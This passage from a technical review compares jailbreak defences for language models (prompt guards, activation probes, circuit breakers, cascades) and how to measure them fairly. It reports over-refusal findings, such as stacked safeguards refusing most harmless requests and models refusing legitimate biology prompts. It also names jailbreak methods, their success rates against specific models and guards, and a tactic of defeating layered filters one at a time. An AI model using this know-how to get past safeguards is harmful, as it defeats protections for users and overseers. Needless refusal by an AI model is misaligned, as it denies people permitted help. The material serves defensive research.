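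Hidden State Guard was much weaker against attacks in other languages and in multi-turn conversations. Xu and colleagues found that successful prompts from each attack method form a separate cluster in a model's early layers. A classifier could learn to recognise these clusters instead of harmful content, and would then struggle with an attack unlike its training examples. The tests of ordinary use consisted of mathematics and logic problems, which a guard is unlikely to mistake for harmful requests, so it may raise many false alarms in practice despite its near-perfect scores.

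Circuit breakers gave some protection against every attack but were less consistent between models. On Llama 3, they cut the success rate of ActorBreaker, a multi-turn attack, from 68% to about 51%, a relative reduction of only 24%. The original circuit-breaker tests used only single prompts, so this result is evidence that the protection carries over poorly to conversations.

### Old attacks and newer models

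The main defence results from Luo and Han and from Wang and colleagues come from old models, and some of the attacks are out of date too. Three persona templates from 2023, DAN, AIM and Developer Mode, did worse than plain requests on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. On Vicuna, each still reached at least 95% of goals within five attempts, compared with 58% for plain requests. AIM had already stopped working on GPT-3.5, where it reached 2% of goals while plain requests reached 46%.

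Luo and Han left fixed persona templates such as DAN out of their defence tests, and suggest that developers trained newer models to refuse them. A guard that blocks DAN adds little protection to a model that already refuses it. Refusal suppression is about as old but still works better, achieving 38% of goals on GPT-4o compared with 7% for plain requests.

The developers of a guard may have included published jailbreak templates in its training data, so Prompt Guard's perfect score against refusal suppression may show only that it recognises a well-known prompt. Its result against SequentialBreak, where attackers could still achieve 57% of goals, probably better indicates how it handles less familiar templates.

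Newer models are still vulnerable to attacks that a guard could stop. Without a guard, Luo and Han's five attacks each succeeded on between 28.5% and 99.5% of 200 goals on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4-mini resisted three of them well, but Adaptive succeeded on 74% of goals and ReNeLLM on 52%. When the guards read only the prompt, ReNeLLM was the hardest attack to stop on both models. With Prompt Guard and WildGuard running together, it still succeeded on 57% of goals on Gemini and 21.5% on GPT-5.4-mini, while no other attack exceeded 14%. Combinations that also checked the answer cut ReNeLLM to 6% or less, and SequentialBreak then became the hardest attack to stop on Gemini.

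Hong and colleagues found that a single attack can succeed against a newer model far more often than the average attack does. GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers in fewer than 5% of cases on average across 16 attacks, but in 42% under LLM-Fuzzer (also called GPTFuzzer). Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 11%, but CodeChameleon, which disguises requests as encoded text and code, succeeded 68% of the time. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Llama 3, Prompt Guard flagged every LLM-Fuzzer prompt, so a small classifier like it might help GPT-5.2 more than you would expect from its average. It would probably help Claude Sonnet 4 less if it does not recognise CodeChameleon's encoding.

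None of these four studies tests adversarial training as a separate defence, so none compares all four families. Larger benchmarks include PandaGuard, AISafetyLab and TeleAI-Safety. Hong and colleagues list PandaGuard as covering 49 models, 19 attacks and 12 defences. According to Luo and Han, earlier comparisons of this kind have consistently found that no defence is best in every case. The closest thing to a shared test of the two families that can change a model's weights is the original circuit-breaker paper's comparison with R2D2.

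## Why defences are combined, and when combining fails

No single defence stops every kind of attack, so developers run several together. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the aim as depending less on any one safeguard. If one fails, another may still prevent the harm, limit it or raise an alert.

The argument for combining defences depends on the assumptions that defences using different evidence miss different attacks, that an attacker has to get past all of them with the same prompt, and that the extra false alarms and computation are acceptable.

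### Filling each other's gaps

A perplexity filter and Prompt Guard react to different features of a prompt, so each might catch what the other misses. Luo and Han ran both in front of Vicuna and blocked a prompt if either one flagged it. The perplexity filter flagged DSN's gibberish suffixes, and the attack then succeeded on only 1% of goals. Prompt Guard flagged the refusal-suppression template, which succeeded on none. But ReNeLLM, in which a language model writes the prompts, still succeeded on 86%. SequentialBreak, which hides the request among other tasks, succeeded on 57%, the same as with Prompt Guard alone. Running the two defences together doesn't solve this problem because both are weak against new, fluent text.

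Replacing the perplexity filter with WildGuard, which looks for harmful requests, cut ReNeLLM to 43% and SequentialBreak to 9%. Adding gpt-oss-safeguard as a third check cut them to 16% and 6%. Some additions helped much less. When Luo and Han added the guard model YuFeng-XGuard-Reason to Llama Guard, ReNeLLM fell from 39% to 27% of goals, but SequentialBreak stayed at 97%.

Luo and Han recommend three combinations for operators with different priorities. They measured attack success on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and usefulness by having a judge compare three newer models' answers to ordinary requests with a reference model's. The delay is the average extra time Llama 3.1 8B took to respond.

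| Priority | Before the model answers | After the model answers | Average cut in attack success | Change in usefulness | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Prompt Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, safety reminder | Llama Guard, WildGuard, GuardReasoner | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 seconds |
| Usefulness | Prompt Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard | Llama Guard, WildGuard | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 seconds |
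| Low memory use | Prompt Guard, WildGuard | None | 86.7% | −9.6% | −0.02 seconds |

The low-memory pair saved a little time, probably because the model doesn't have to answer a blocked prompt.

They then tested the combinations on two newer models with 200 harmful goals. The false positive rate is the share of XSTest's 250 harmless requests that the system rejected. Without a defence, neither model rejected any of these harmless requests.

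| Priority | Model | Average cut in attack success | ReNeLLM success remaining | Change in usefulness | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 0% | +1.4% | 7.6% |
| Security | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 96.3% | 0% | −0.5% | 8.0% |
| Usefulness | GPT-5.4-mini | 92.3% | 0% | −1.9% | 8.0% |
| Usefulness | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 96.1% | 6% | −2.5% | 7.2% |
| Low memory use | GPT-5.4-mini | 90.4% | 21.5% | −6.3% | 1.2% |
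| Low memory use | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.8% | 57% | −10.1% | 1.2% |

The average relative reduction in attack success can be misleading because it gives every attack the same weight, even those that rarely worked without the defence. On GPT-5.4-mini, the usefulness and low-memory combinations have similar averages, but the usefulness combination left no attack with a success rate above 1%, while the low-memory combination left ReNeLLM at 21.5%. DSN lowers the usefulness combination's average because its success rate fell by only 75%, from 2% to 0.5%.

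The low-memory pair also has the lowest false positive rate on XSTest, but the largest loss of usefulness. It can only block prompts, so nearly all of that loss must come from rejecting ordinary requests. XSTest evidently doesn't capture most of these rejections. The heavier combinations rejected more XSTest prompts, but Luo and Han found that some of these were extreme borderline cases, such as requests for a fictional character's credit card details.

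### When two guards miss the same attacks

If two guards made independent errors, very few attacks would get past both. Luo and Han did not test for independence, but their results allow a rough calculation. They sent the Adaptive attack, which joins a template to a suffix, to Vicuna 1,500 times. It succeeded in 83.27% of attempts without a guard, 1.47% with Llama Guard and 6.20% with WildGuard. Llama Guard therefore let through about 1.8% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, and WildGuard about 7.4%. If their errors were independent, the success rate with both guards would be

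0.8327 × (0.0147 / 0.8327) × (0.0620 / 0.8327) ≈ 0.0011

The calculated rate was 0.11%, or fewer than two of the 1,500 attempts, but the observed rate was 0.73%, or 11 attempts. The difference was even larger for refusal suppression on GPT-3.5, where the same calculation gives 0.08% and the observed rate was 1.80%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a general formula for two defences that receive the same inputs:

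P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of attacks that each defence misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. For Llama Guard and WildGuard in the Vicuna example, ρ is about 0.22. When guards rarely fail, even a weak correlation greatly increases the number of attacks that get past both, here nearly sevenfold. Running both was still worthwhile, because together they let through half as many attacks as Llama Guard alone.

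Some of these shared misses may be errors by the judge. If it mistakes a harmless answer for harmful help, two guards that correctly allow the answer both appear to have failed. In Luo and Han's check on answers from defended models, their judge agreed with human labels 90% of the time, so such errors could account for several of the 11 attempts. The harmful goals also vary in difficulty. Both guards may allow a borderline request, and a model may be far more likely to answer some requests than others.

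Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how much the difficulty of the requests matters. They used an automated search for readable prompts to attack Vicuna, both unprotected and with each of seven safeguards separately. The safeguards included a perplexity filter, a guard model, two probes and a voting method like SmoothLLM. They ran the search three times in each condition on the same 100 harmful requests.

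Separate attack runs on the undefended model tended to succeed on the same requests, with an average correlation of 0.62. For pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, the correlation between their failures ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. No pair's failures overlapped clearly more than the successes of two attacks on the undefended model. How readily the undefended model answered each request explained 71% of the association between failures in these pairs.

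Two defences that never intervene will fail on the same prompts, however different their methods are. A high correlation between failures is therefore weak evidence that two defences share a blind spot, unless researchers also run the attacks on the undefended model. The study provides less evidence about strong defences, because four of the seven safeguards left almost all of the model's answers to attack prompts unchanged.

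Anthropic's results for stronger detectors are more encouraging. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compared detectors on exchanges from human attackers. The scores of a probe and a guard model were less correlated than those of two guard models, although all three detectors had similar training data. Averaging the probe's score with the guard's also stopped more attacks than averaging the two guards' scores, even though a probe takes almost no compute to run.

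The researchers chose the weights for these averages using the same attacks they tested on, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new attacks. But equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the guard, so tuning doesn't explain most of the advantage. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites a study in which probes defended better than language models against attacks written in cipher. The protected model may understand these messages even if a separate guard can't.

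### How layers affect one another

Test results for separate defences don't reliably predict how well they will work together. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked six of their safeguards as one system, without the guard model. Based on which requests had defeated each safeguard separately, their attack should have succeeded on 47% of requests, but it succeeded on 57%. The best single safeguard had allowed 65%, so combining them helped, but less than half as much as the separate tests had suggested. They also tested four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

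With the guard model included, the attack success rate was 2%, but the guard model alone reduced it to 3%. But when a language model rewrote the prompts instead, 19% of attacks got past the guard model, even though this method tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts. A system with seven layers may therefore get nearly all of its protection from one of them, and be as vulnerable as that layer to a new kind of attack.

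Interactions between the layers also increased over-refusal. Without any safeguard, Vicuna refused 8% of 100 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. For 60% of the requests, at least one safeguard led to a refusal when it ran alone. With all seven active, the system refused 83%, including 23 requests that it had answered when each safeguard ran alone. Two of the safeguards change how the model answers: one adds a system prompt that encourages refusals, and the other has the model answer several altered copies of each request. Together they seem to have caused refusals that neither caused alone.

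Luo and Han found that adding a defence can reduce one attack's success and increase another's. A safety reminder did little on its own. When they added it to a system with two guards on the prompt and three on the answer, SequentialBreak's success rate on Vicuna fell from 19% to 5%, but ReNeLLM's rose from 1% to 5%. They selected the best defences at each stage before combining the stages, and they acknowledge that this could miss two defences that look weak separately but work well together.

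### Rules for combining verdicts

How an extra defence affects false alarms depends on how the system combines the defences' verdicts. Suppose two detectors each flag 1% of harmless requests, and the system blocks anything that either one flags. The combined false positive rate is 1% if they always flag the same harmless requests and 2% if they never do. Overlap between detectors therefore reduces false alarms in this setup, even though it makes the pair weaker against attacks.

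If two detectors each have a 1% false-positive rate, a system that blocks only what both flag can't exceed that rate, but an attacker needs to evade only one of them. JBShield has this weakness because it flags a prompt only when it detects both of two concepts.

Averaging the detectors' scores reflects how confident each detector is. Suppose a positive score indicates harm and the system blocks any average above zero. If a probe gives a score of 3 and a guard gives −1, the average is 1 and the system blocks the answer. If the guard gives −5, the average is −1 and the answer goes through, although a rule that needs only one flag would have blocked it. An operator can also set the combined score's threshold to keep false alarms at a chosen level, as Anthropic did in its comparison.

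A cascade checks all traffic with a method that needs little compute, then passes suspicious cases to a second check that needs more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* traces the idea to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, which discarded most candidates in a quick first step. The first check can raise many false alarms because each one only triggers the second check. But an attack that the first check misses never reaches the second, so an attacker has to get past only one of the two checks.

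| Rule | Effect on false alarms | What an attack must do to get through |
|---|---|---|
| Block if any detector flags | Can reach the sum of the separate rates | Evade every detector |
| Block only if all detectors flag | Can't exceed the lowest separate rate | Evade one detector |
| Average the scores | Depends on the threshold for the combined score | Keep the average below the threshold |
| Escalate suspicious cases | Only those that remain after the costlier check | Evade the cheap check or pass the costlier one |

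A cascade can also escalate the cases where its first check is least certain, instead of those that look most harmful. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tested this approach with a probe as the first check and a language model as the second. The cascade outperformed either method alone across a range of computing budgets, even when the language model was less accurate than the probe. The task was to recognise high-stakes conversations, not jailbreaks. An attacker might be able to make the probe confidently wrong, and the cascade would then not send the conversation to the language model.

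### Anthropic's production cascade

Anthropic built its cascade to use less compute than the exchange classifier, the guard model that reads the prompt and answer together. In an early version, a smaller guard model read every exchange and passed about 10% of them to a larger one. It used less than a fifth as much compute as the exchange classifier, partly because of other engineering improvements. The smaller guard accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute because it read every exchange.

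The production version replaces the smaller guard with a probe on the activations of the protected model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a guard model fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The system then bases its decision on both scores:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(guard)

The design therefore uses both escalation and averaging. A low guard score can outweigh a false alarm from the probe, but a high probe score still counts against an exchange that the guard scores as only mildly suspicious.

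Anthropic tested the system on its production traffic for a month starting 1 December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Refusing everything the probe escalated would have made refusals about 110 times as common. The cascade needed roughly a fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the new system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported for the first Constitutional Classifiers in 2025. The new rate is not an improvement on Anthropic's more recent systems, since the exchange classifier refused 0.038% of production traffic and the earlier cascade refused 0.036%. The clearest gain is that the new system uses less compute.

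Human attackers spent more than 1,700 hours making about 198,000 attempts to get help with weapons. They found one high-risk vulnerability, and no attack worked on all eight test questions.

Attackers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in the earlier cascade in 569,000 attempts. If the new production cascade were equally vulnerable, they would find one or none in 198,000 attempts about half the time. The test is therefore weak evidence that the new cascade is more robust, but it is no evidence that the large saving made it weaker. The attackers in this test may not have been the strongest available. Experts outside the bug bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the earlier cascade, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

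### Defeating layers one at a time

Layers offer less protection if a system reveals which of them refused a request, because an attacker can then attack each one separately. FAR.AI's *Layered AI defenses have holes* reports that an attack that targeted the layers one at a time succeeded 71% of the time on a set of weapons-related questions, while conventional attacks on the same system never succeeded. FAR.AI tested an experimental system built from open-weight models, and its filters were probably weaker than those of a large commercial service.

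FAR.AI recommends that refusals look the same and take the same time, whichever layer produces them. It also advises developers to keep their filter models separate from the models they release, since attackers could otherwise practise on a close copy of the filter. Developers should test each layer separately, and also test the whole system against attacks designed for several layers.

Uniform refusals may be difficult to achieve. A cascade may take longer over the exchanges it escalates, so an attacker could infer from the delay that the first check found something suspicious. Services also have good reasons to explain a refusal. The notice that Claude Fable 5's users received after a fallback is useful to someone with a harmless question about proteins, but an attacker can also learn from it that a classifier flagged the request.

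## Fair comparison: measuring success, false alarms and cost alike

A defence that lets through 5% of attacks in one study may be weaker than one that lets through 20% in another. The studies may count repeated attempts differently or judge success by different standards, and the first defence may also block far more harmless requests.

### What an attack success rate counts

Suppose a study makes N attempts at each of D harmful goals. Let I(d, n) be 1 if attempt n on goal d succeeds and 0 if it fails. Luo and Han distinguish three quantities that researchers call the attack success rate. The first is the average over all attempts:

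ASR(average) = Σ I(d, n) / (D × N), summed over all goals and attempts

The second counts a goal as reached if at least one attempt succeeds:

ASR(any of N) = Σ maxₙ I(d, n) / D, summed over all goals

The third applies the same rule to an attack's variants, such as translations of a request into nine languages. A goal counts as reached if any variant v succeeds:

ASR(any variant) = Σ maxᵥ I(d, v) / D, summed over all goals

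Luo and Han combine the last two in their own figures. They fix the total number of attempts, so an attack with three variants and a budget of 36 attempts tries each variant 12 times.

A model can look much safer when success is measured per attempt rather than per goal. When Luo and Han sent Vicuna plain harmful requests, it gave harmful help in 32.9% of attempts, but it did so at least once within 80 attempts for 98% of goals. Both figures come from the same 8,000 answers.

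The gap between the per-attempt and per-goal success rates depends on how the successes are spread over the goals. Claude Sonnet 4 gave harmful help in 3.5% of plain attempts. If every goal had the same 3.5% chance on each attempt, 80 attempts per goal would succeed at least once on about 94% of the goals. The actual figure was only 9%, because all the successes came from nine goals, on which the model gave harmful help about 39% of the time. Luo and Han suggest that some goals in the set may no longer break newer safety policies.

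Counting success per attempt or per goal can also change which of two defences ranks higher. Adaptive, the attack that joins a template to a suffix, succeeded in 6.2% of attempts when WildGuard read Vicuna's answers and in 10.2% when gpt-oss-safeguard read the prompts. Within 15 attempts, however, it achieved 24% of goals against WildGuard and 18% against gpt-oss-safeguard, so repetition again helped the attacker more against the guard that read answers.

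### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, a condition they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must validly measure its quantity.

One of their examples fails the first condition. An earlier study reported that an attack based on changing the model's sampling settings succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for GCG. But the first attack generated 392 answers to each request and kept the one a scoring model rated highest, while GCG got a single answer. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

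The second condition can fail because the "harmful" requests are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 requests, each meant to break providers' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that OpenAI's policy clearly prohibited answering one of the ten requests about political activities and clearly allowed answering two, while the other seven were borderline. The original study had reported a success rate of over 80% for this category on GPT-4 and presented it as a failure to enforce the policy.

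### A guard's pass rate and the system's success rate

For a guard that checks prompts, the guard pass rate and the attack success rate are related as follows:

attack success rate = guard pass rate × share of passed attacks that get harmful help

The second factor depends on the protected model's own refusals. Wang and colleagues report both rates for Llama 3 8B, averaged over nine attacks.

| Guard | What it reads | Guard pass rate | Attack success rate |
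|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 23.7% |
| Perplexity filter | Prompt | 95.8% | 23.9% |
| Llama Guard | Prompt | 70.4% | 22.7% |
| Llama Guard | Prompt and answer | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| GuardReasoner | Prompt | 28.0% | 13.5% |
| GuardReasoner | Prompt and answer | 14.1% | 14.1% |

The attack success rate hardly changes when Llama Guard reads the answer as well as the prompt, even though the guard's pass rate falls sharply. The pass rate falls because the two versions count misses differently. Every unflagged attack is a miss for a guard that reads only prompts, but once the guard reads answers, only harmful answers count, so the model's refusals lower the pass rate. The attack success rate can also mislead if it is reported without a baseline. With the perplexity filter it is 23.9%, about the same as the 23.7% for Llama 3 without the filter.

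An operator protecting a particular model needs to know the attack success rate of the whole system, with and without the guard. The prompt guard's pass rate better predicts how it would perform in front of another model, especially one that refuses less.

### How reliable the judges are

Paying human experts to label thousands of answers is too expensive, so most studies use a model as the judge. Luo and Han compared the verdicts of four such judges with their own labels for 500 answers. The table gives the share of answers on which each judge matched their labels.

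| Judge | Answers from undefended models | Answers from defended models |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 82.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4 with a grading prompt | 81.4% | 84.7% |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small text classifier | 71.4% | 74.7% |
| ShieldLM | 69.4% | 78.7% |

The figures for undefended models seem to include four experiments that Luo and Han picked because the automated labels looked doubtful, which would partly explain why the figures are lower.

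Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judging methods on two sets of human-labelled answers, using the same general-purpose language model for the five methods that need one. JADES, which splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, agreed with the human labels most often, at 92.3% on one set and 95.2% on the other. StrongREJECT came second, with 89.5% and 93.0%. The methods that asked a model for a single overall verdict did worse.

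A judge can agree with human labels most of the time and still be seriously biased. The second set contained 330 answers, none of them refusals, and people had labelled 73 as successful jailbreaks. JailbreakBench's judge agreed with the labels 85.5% of the time, but a judge that called every attack a failure would have agreed 78% of the time. The precision and recall that Mu reports imply that JailbreakBench's judge counted about 85 successes, of which about 30 were wrong.

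JADES and JailMeter, another of the six methods, each come from a research group that had also created one of the two datasets, and each group may have built its own idea of success into its data. JADES also came first on the JailMeter group's dataset, which makes its lead more convincing. Both datasets are in English only.

A judge's errors matter most when they differ between the systems under comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues express the measured rate as

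expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it counts as successes. In their example, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. Yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60% if the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, but 90% and 30% on the second.

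If researchers know both error rates, they can correct the result:

α = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 50% for both systems. The correction requires human labels for a sample of answers from every system, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each system and each attack. They cite judges that often misclassified one of the ways Claude 2.1 declined harmful requests but seldom made this mistake with other models. A defence that changes the style of a model's answers can cause the same problem in tests.

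### Successful attacks with poor answers

A judge can correctly decide that a model tried to help with a harmful request even though the answer is wrong. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this effect using harmless questions. They made models refuse questions about mathematics or biology, applied eight jailbreaks to get past the refusals, and checked the answers against the known correct ones. They defined the tax as

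jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

and counted only questions that the jailbroken model did not refuse. Attacks with similar success rates had very different taxes. Showing the model many examples of compliance cost little accuracy, while PAIR and TAP, which rewrite the request, cut it by up to 92% in mathematics.

The two disguises that *Constitutional Classifiers++* tested on Claude Opus 4 reduced its accuracy on GPQA Diamond by 34% and 56% relative to normal. Each question has four options, so the lower score, 32.3%, is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Attacks using either disguise might still count as successes in a test that checks only whether the model complied.

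This loss has shrunk as models have improved. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost 7.7%. Many of the attacks used ciphers, which the stronger models could decode more reliably. The strongest attack reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%.

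Jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that required more reasoning, and in preliminary tests on a task with several steps, a version of Opus 4.6 performed 40% worse. Zhu and colleagues still advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a frontier model much less capable. A fair test of a defence should report how useful the answers that get past it are, since two defences with equal attack success rates may give an attacker very different amounts of help.

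### The same false positive rate on the same traffic

A detector's threshold sets the balance between missed attacks and false alarms. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guard models and found that this balance varied widely. Llama Guard 2 and the ShieldGemma models blocked safe content much more often than they missed unsafe content. Comparing guards at their default settings therefore partly measures how cautious their developers chose to be.

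Researchers can compare detectors more fairly by setting each threshold to give the same false positive rate on the same harmless traffic, then measuring how many attacks each detector catches. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) retested the detector from Zhang and colleagues that follows a prompt's neighbours from layer to layer. The threshold was set to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a collection of instructions written for training chat models. The detector flagged close to 5% of other Dolly prompts, but between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the protected model. Setting the threshold with the same number of real-user prompts gave fewer false alarms, so the main problem was the kind of prompt rather than the sample size.

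A very strict target can fail in the same way. *SALLIE* (2026) set the threshold of its hidden-state detector to flag at most 0.1% of harmless examples in validation, but one version flagged 6% of harmless text in the final test, 60 times the target.

Even large public collections of real conversations are an imperfect substitute for a service's own traffic. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's older pair of classifiers and its exchange classifier were both set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On production traffic, the older pair refused 0.073% and the exchange classifier refused 0.038%.

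Measuring a low false positive rate also takes many examples. If a detector raises no alarms on n harmless prompts, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A detector that raises no alarms on 250 harmless prompts could therefore still have a rate of 1.2%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

### When attacks are rare

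The share of a detector's flags that are correct, its precision, also depends on how common attacks are:

precision = a × d / (a × d + (1 − a) × f)

Here a is the share of traffic that consists of attacks, d is the share of attacks that the detector catches, and f is its false positive rate. Suppose a million exchanges include 100 attacks and the detector catches 95% of them. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, it raises 95 correct flags and about 5,000 false ones, so about 2% of its flags are correct. At a rate of 0.05%, it raises about 500 false flags, and about 16% of its flags are correct.

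Catching all 100 attacks instead of 95 would hardly change the first result. If reviewers spent two minutes on each flag, they would need about 170 hours at the higher false positive rate and 20 at the lower one.

AUROC, a common summary score, does not show how many of a detector's alerts will be false when attacks are rare. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, so it does not depend on how common attacks are. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports results for a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). With attacks making up 2% of cases and a threshold that caught 80% of them, the detector raised 12.2 false alerts for every correct one. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless cases but 38.7% of difficult ones, so the share of its alerts that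 were correct also depended on which harmless cases the test included.

### Comparing a detector with a retrained model

With adversarial training and circuit breakers, researchers can measure how many harmless requests the retrained model refuses, but they can't set that rate to 0.1% the way they can with a probe.

One solution is to measure how much retraining raises the model's refusal rate on harmless requests, then let the detector block the same additional share. The original circuit-breaker paper did roughly this with its probes. Circuit breakers added four percentage points to Llama 3's refusals of harmless WildChat requests, so a detector in front of the original Llama 3 could block about 4% of those requests in addition to the ones the model itself refuses. Both systems would then turn away harmless requests at the same rate, and researchers could compare their attack success rates.

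A graph with over-refusal on the horizontal axis and attack success on the vertical axis can show more than a comparison at a single matched rate. A detector produces a curve, with one point for each threshold, while a retrained model produces one point. If that point falls below the curve, the retrained model did better in that test. But doing better than a detector doesn't make a poor operating point useful. MixAT, for example, gave Llama 3 a 60% over-refusal rate on XSTest.

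### Tests of over-refusal

XSTest contains 250 harmless requests and 200 unsafe ones, but the over-refusal rate is calculated only from the harmless ones. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) used WildGuard to classify each answer as a refusal or not, and counted unreadable verdicts as "not a refusal", which could make a model look more helpful than it was.

OR-Bench has 80,000 harmless prompts that look toxic. Wang and colleagues tested guards on a random 1,000 of them and on 805 ordinary requests from AlpacaEval. Gradient Cuff had the highest false positive rate on the ordinary requests, at 8.3%. A version of SelfDefend, which asks a second language model to check each prompt, had the highest rate on OR-Bench, at 22.1%. XSTest and OR-Bench contain far more borderline requests than ordinary traffic does, so they show where a defence makes mistakes but can't be used to predict how many of a service's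 users those mistakes will affect.

Scale AI's *Fortress* measures both harmful responses and needless refusals. It pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic. For example, a request for a plan to repeat a crime might be paired with a request for the crime's history. A panel of three models answers four to seven yes-or-no questions about each response to a harmful prompt, and the risk score is the average percentage of "yes" answers. The over-refusal score is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses.

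Among the older models on its leaderboard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a risk score of 13.0 but refused 21.1% of the harmless prompts, while DeepSeek R1 scored 74.4 and refused only 0.5%. The trade-off varied by model. Claude Opus 4 with thinking scored 24.8 and refused 1.9%, doing better on both measures than Claude 3.5 Haiku, which scored 30.4 and refused 13.2%.

Newer models can still be very restrictive in specialised fields. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested prompts about biological research, and three models refused more than half of those written to be legitimate. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of these benign prompts but only 51.9% of the borderline ones, so its refusals did not follow the level of risk. The refusal rate across all models and prompts also depended heavily on the definition of refusal, rising from 30.2% for clear refusals alone to 47.3% when partial answers and responses that did not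 address the request were included.

### Delay, memory and training cost

Wang and colleagues measure a guard's running costs with two differences:

extra delay = response time with the guard − response time without it

extra memory = peak GPU memory with the guard − peak GPU memory without it

A defence that shortens response time isn't always an improvement. In Luo and Han's tests, adding refusal examples and a safety reminder to each prompt cut the average response time by 0.88 seconds but made answers 13.9% less useful. The model may have been faster because it wrote shorter answers or refused more often. Memory use can also be misleading. SmoothLLM needs almost no extra GPU memory because it reuses the protected model, but it makes that model answer each prompt several times.

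Combining such measures into one score requires deciding how much each one matters. Wang and colleagues averaged five measures on a common scale: attack success, pass rate, delay, memory and false positives. Prompt Guard came first and GuardReasoner, reading only prompts, came last. Yet GuardReasoner had the lowest attack success rate, 13.5% against Prompt Guard's 16.3%. Its delay and memory use worsened its overall score, so an operator with plenty of computing power might prefer it.

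Comparing a one-off training cost with a guard's running cost requires an estimate of traffic. If retraining a model costs $200 and a guard costs a hundredth of a cent per request, retraining becomes cheaper after two million requests. This calculation leaves out the cost of testing the retrained model and of repeating the work for each new version. A guard also has training costs, but several models can share the same guard.

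### Luo and Han's fairness rules

Luo and Han adopted five rules for their own comparison:

- Every attacker controls only the user's prompt and sends one message at a time.
- Attacks of the same type get the same number of attempts.
- Defences advance to the attack tests according to how well they preserve usefulness, compared with others of similar complexity.
- Each attack keeps the same number of attempts when it faces a defence.
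- The final choice considers security, usefulness and efficiency together.

The third rule uses rankings because the researchers measure usefulness by comparing a model's answers with those of a reference model. They considered a fixed limit, such as a 10% loss, but found it hard to justify on a relative scale. The rule's disadvantage is that it can exclude a defence before anyone has measured how many attacks it stops.

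The rules also don't require equal false positive rates. The security combination rejected far more of XSTest's harmless requests than the low-memory one, so part of the difference in attack success may come from stricter blocking. The number of attempts is equal only within each type of attack. Because Luo and Han chose their attacks by testing undefended models, they could have missed attacks that work best against a particular defence.

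## Fair comparison: giving every defence an equally strong attacker

Testing every defence against the same known attacks favours defences whose developers trained or tuned them on those attacks. Gemini 2.5, for example, resisted most of the injections written for its predecessor but did much worse against new ones written for Gemini 2.5 itself. A benchmark of public attacks, such as the one from MLCommons, measures how well a model withstands people who copy prompts from the internet, but provides little evidence of how well it would withstand an attacker who has studied the defence.

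Luo and Han used a fixed set of attacks in their comparison because attacks picked to suit a particular defence could look cherry-picked, and running every attack against every defence would have required too many resources. Another approach is to give every attacker the same budget and let each one adapt its prompts to the defence it faces.

### When the forbidden output is one word

Even a very simple rule is hard to enforce against adaptive attacks. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) counted an answer as unsafe only if it contained the word "purple". This left no doubt about what the policy forbade or whether answers were judged correctly. They tested three 7-billion-parameter models with questions likely to elicit the word, such as which colour red and blue make.

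The table shows the share of answers that avoided the word, with a range where the models differed. The last three defences protected models that had already been through the fine-tuning in the first row.

| Defence | Ordinary questions | Attacks prepared for the fine-tuned model | Attacks adapted to this defence |
|---|---|---|---|
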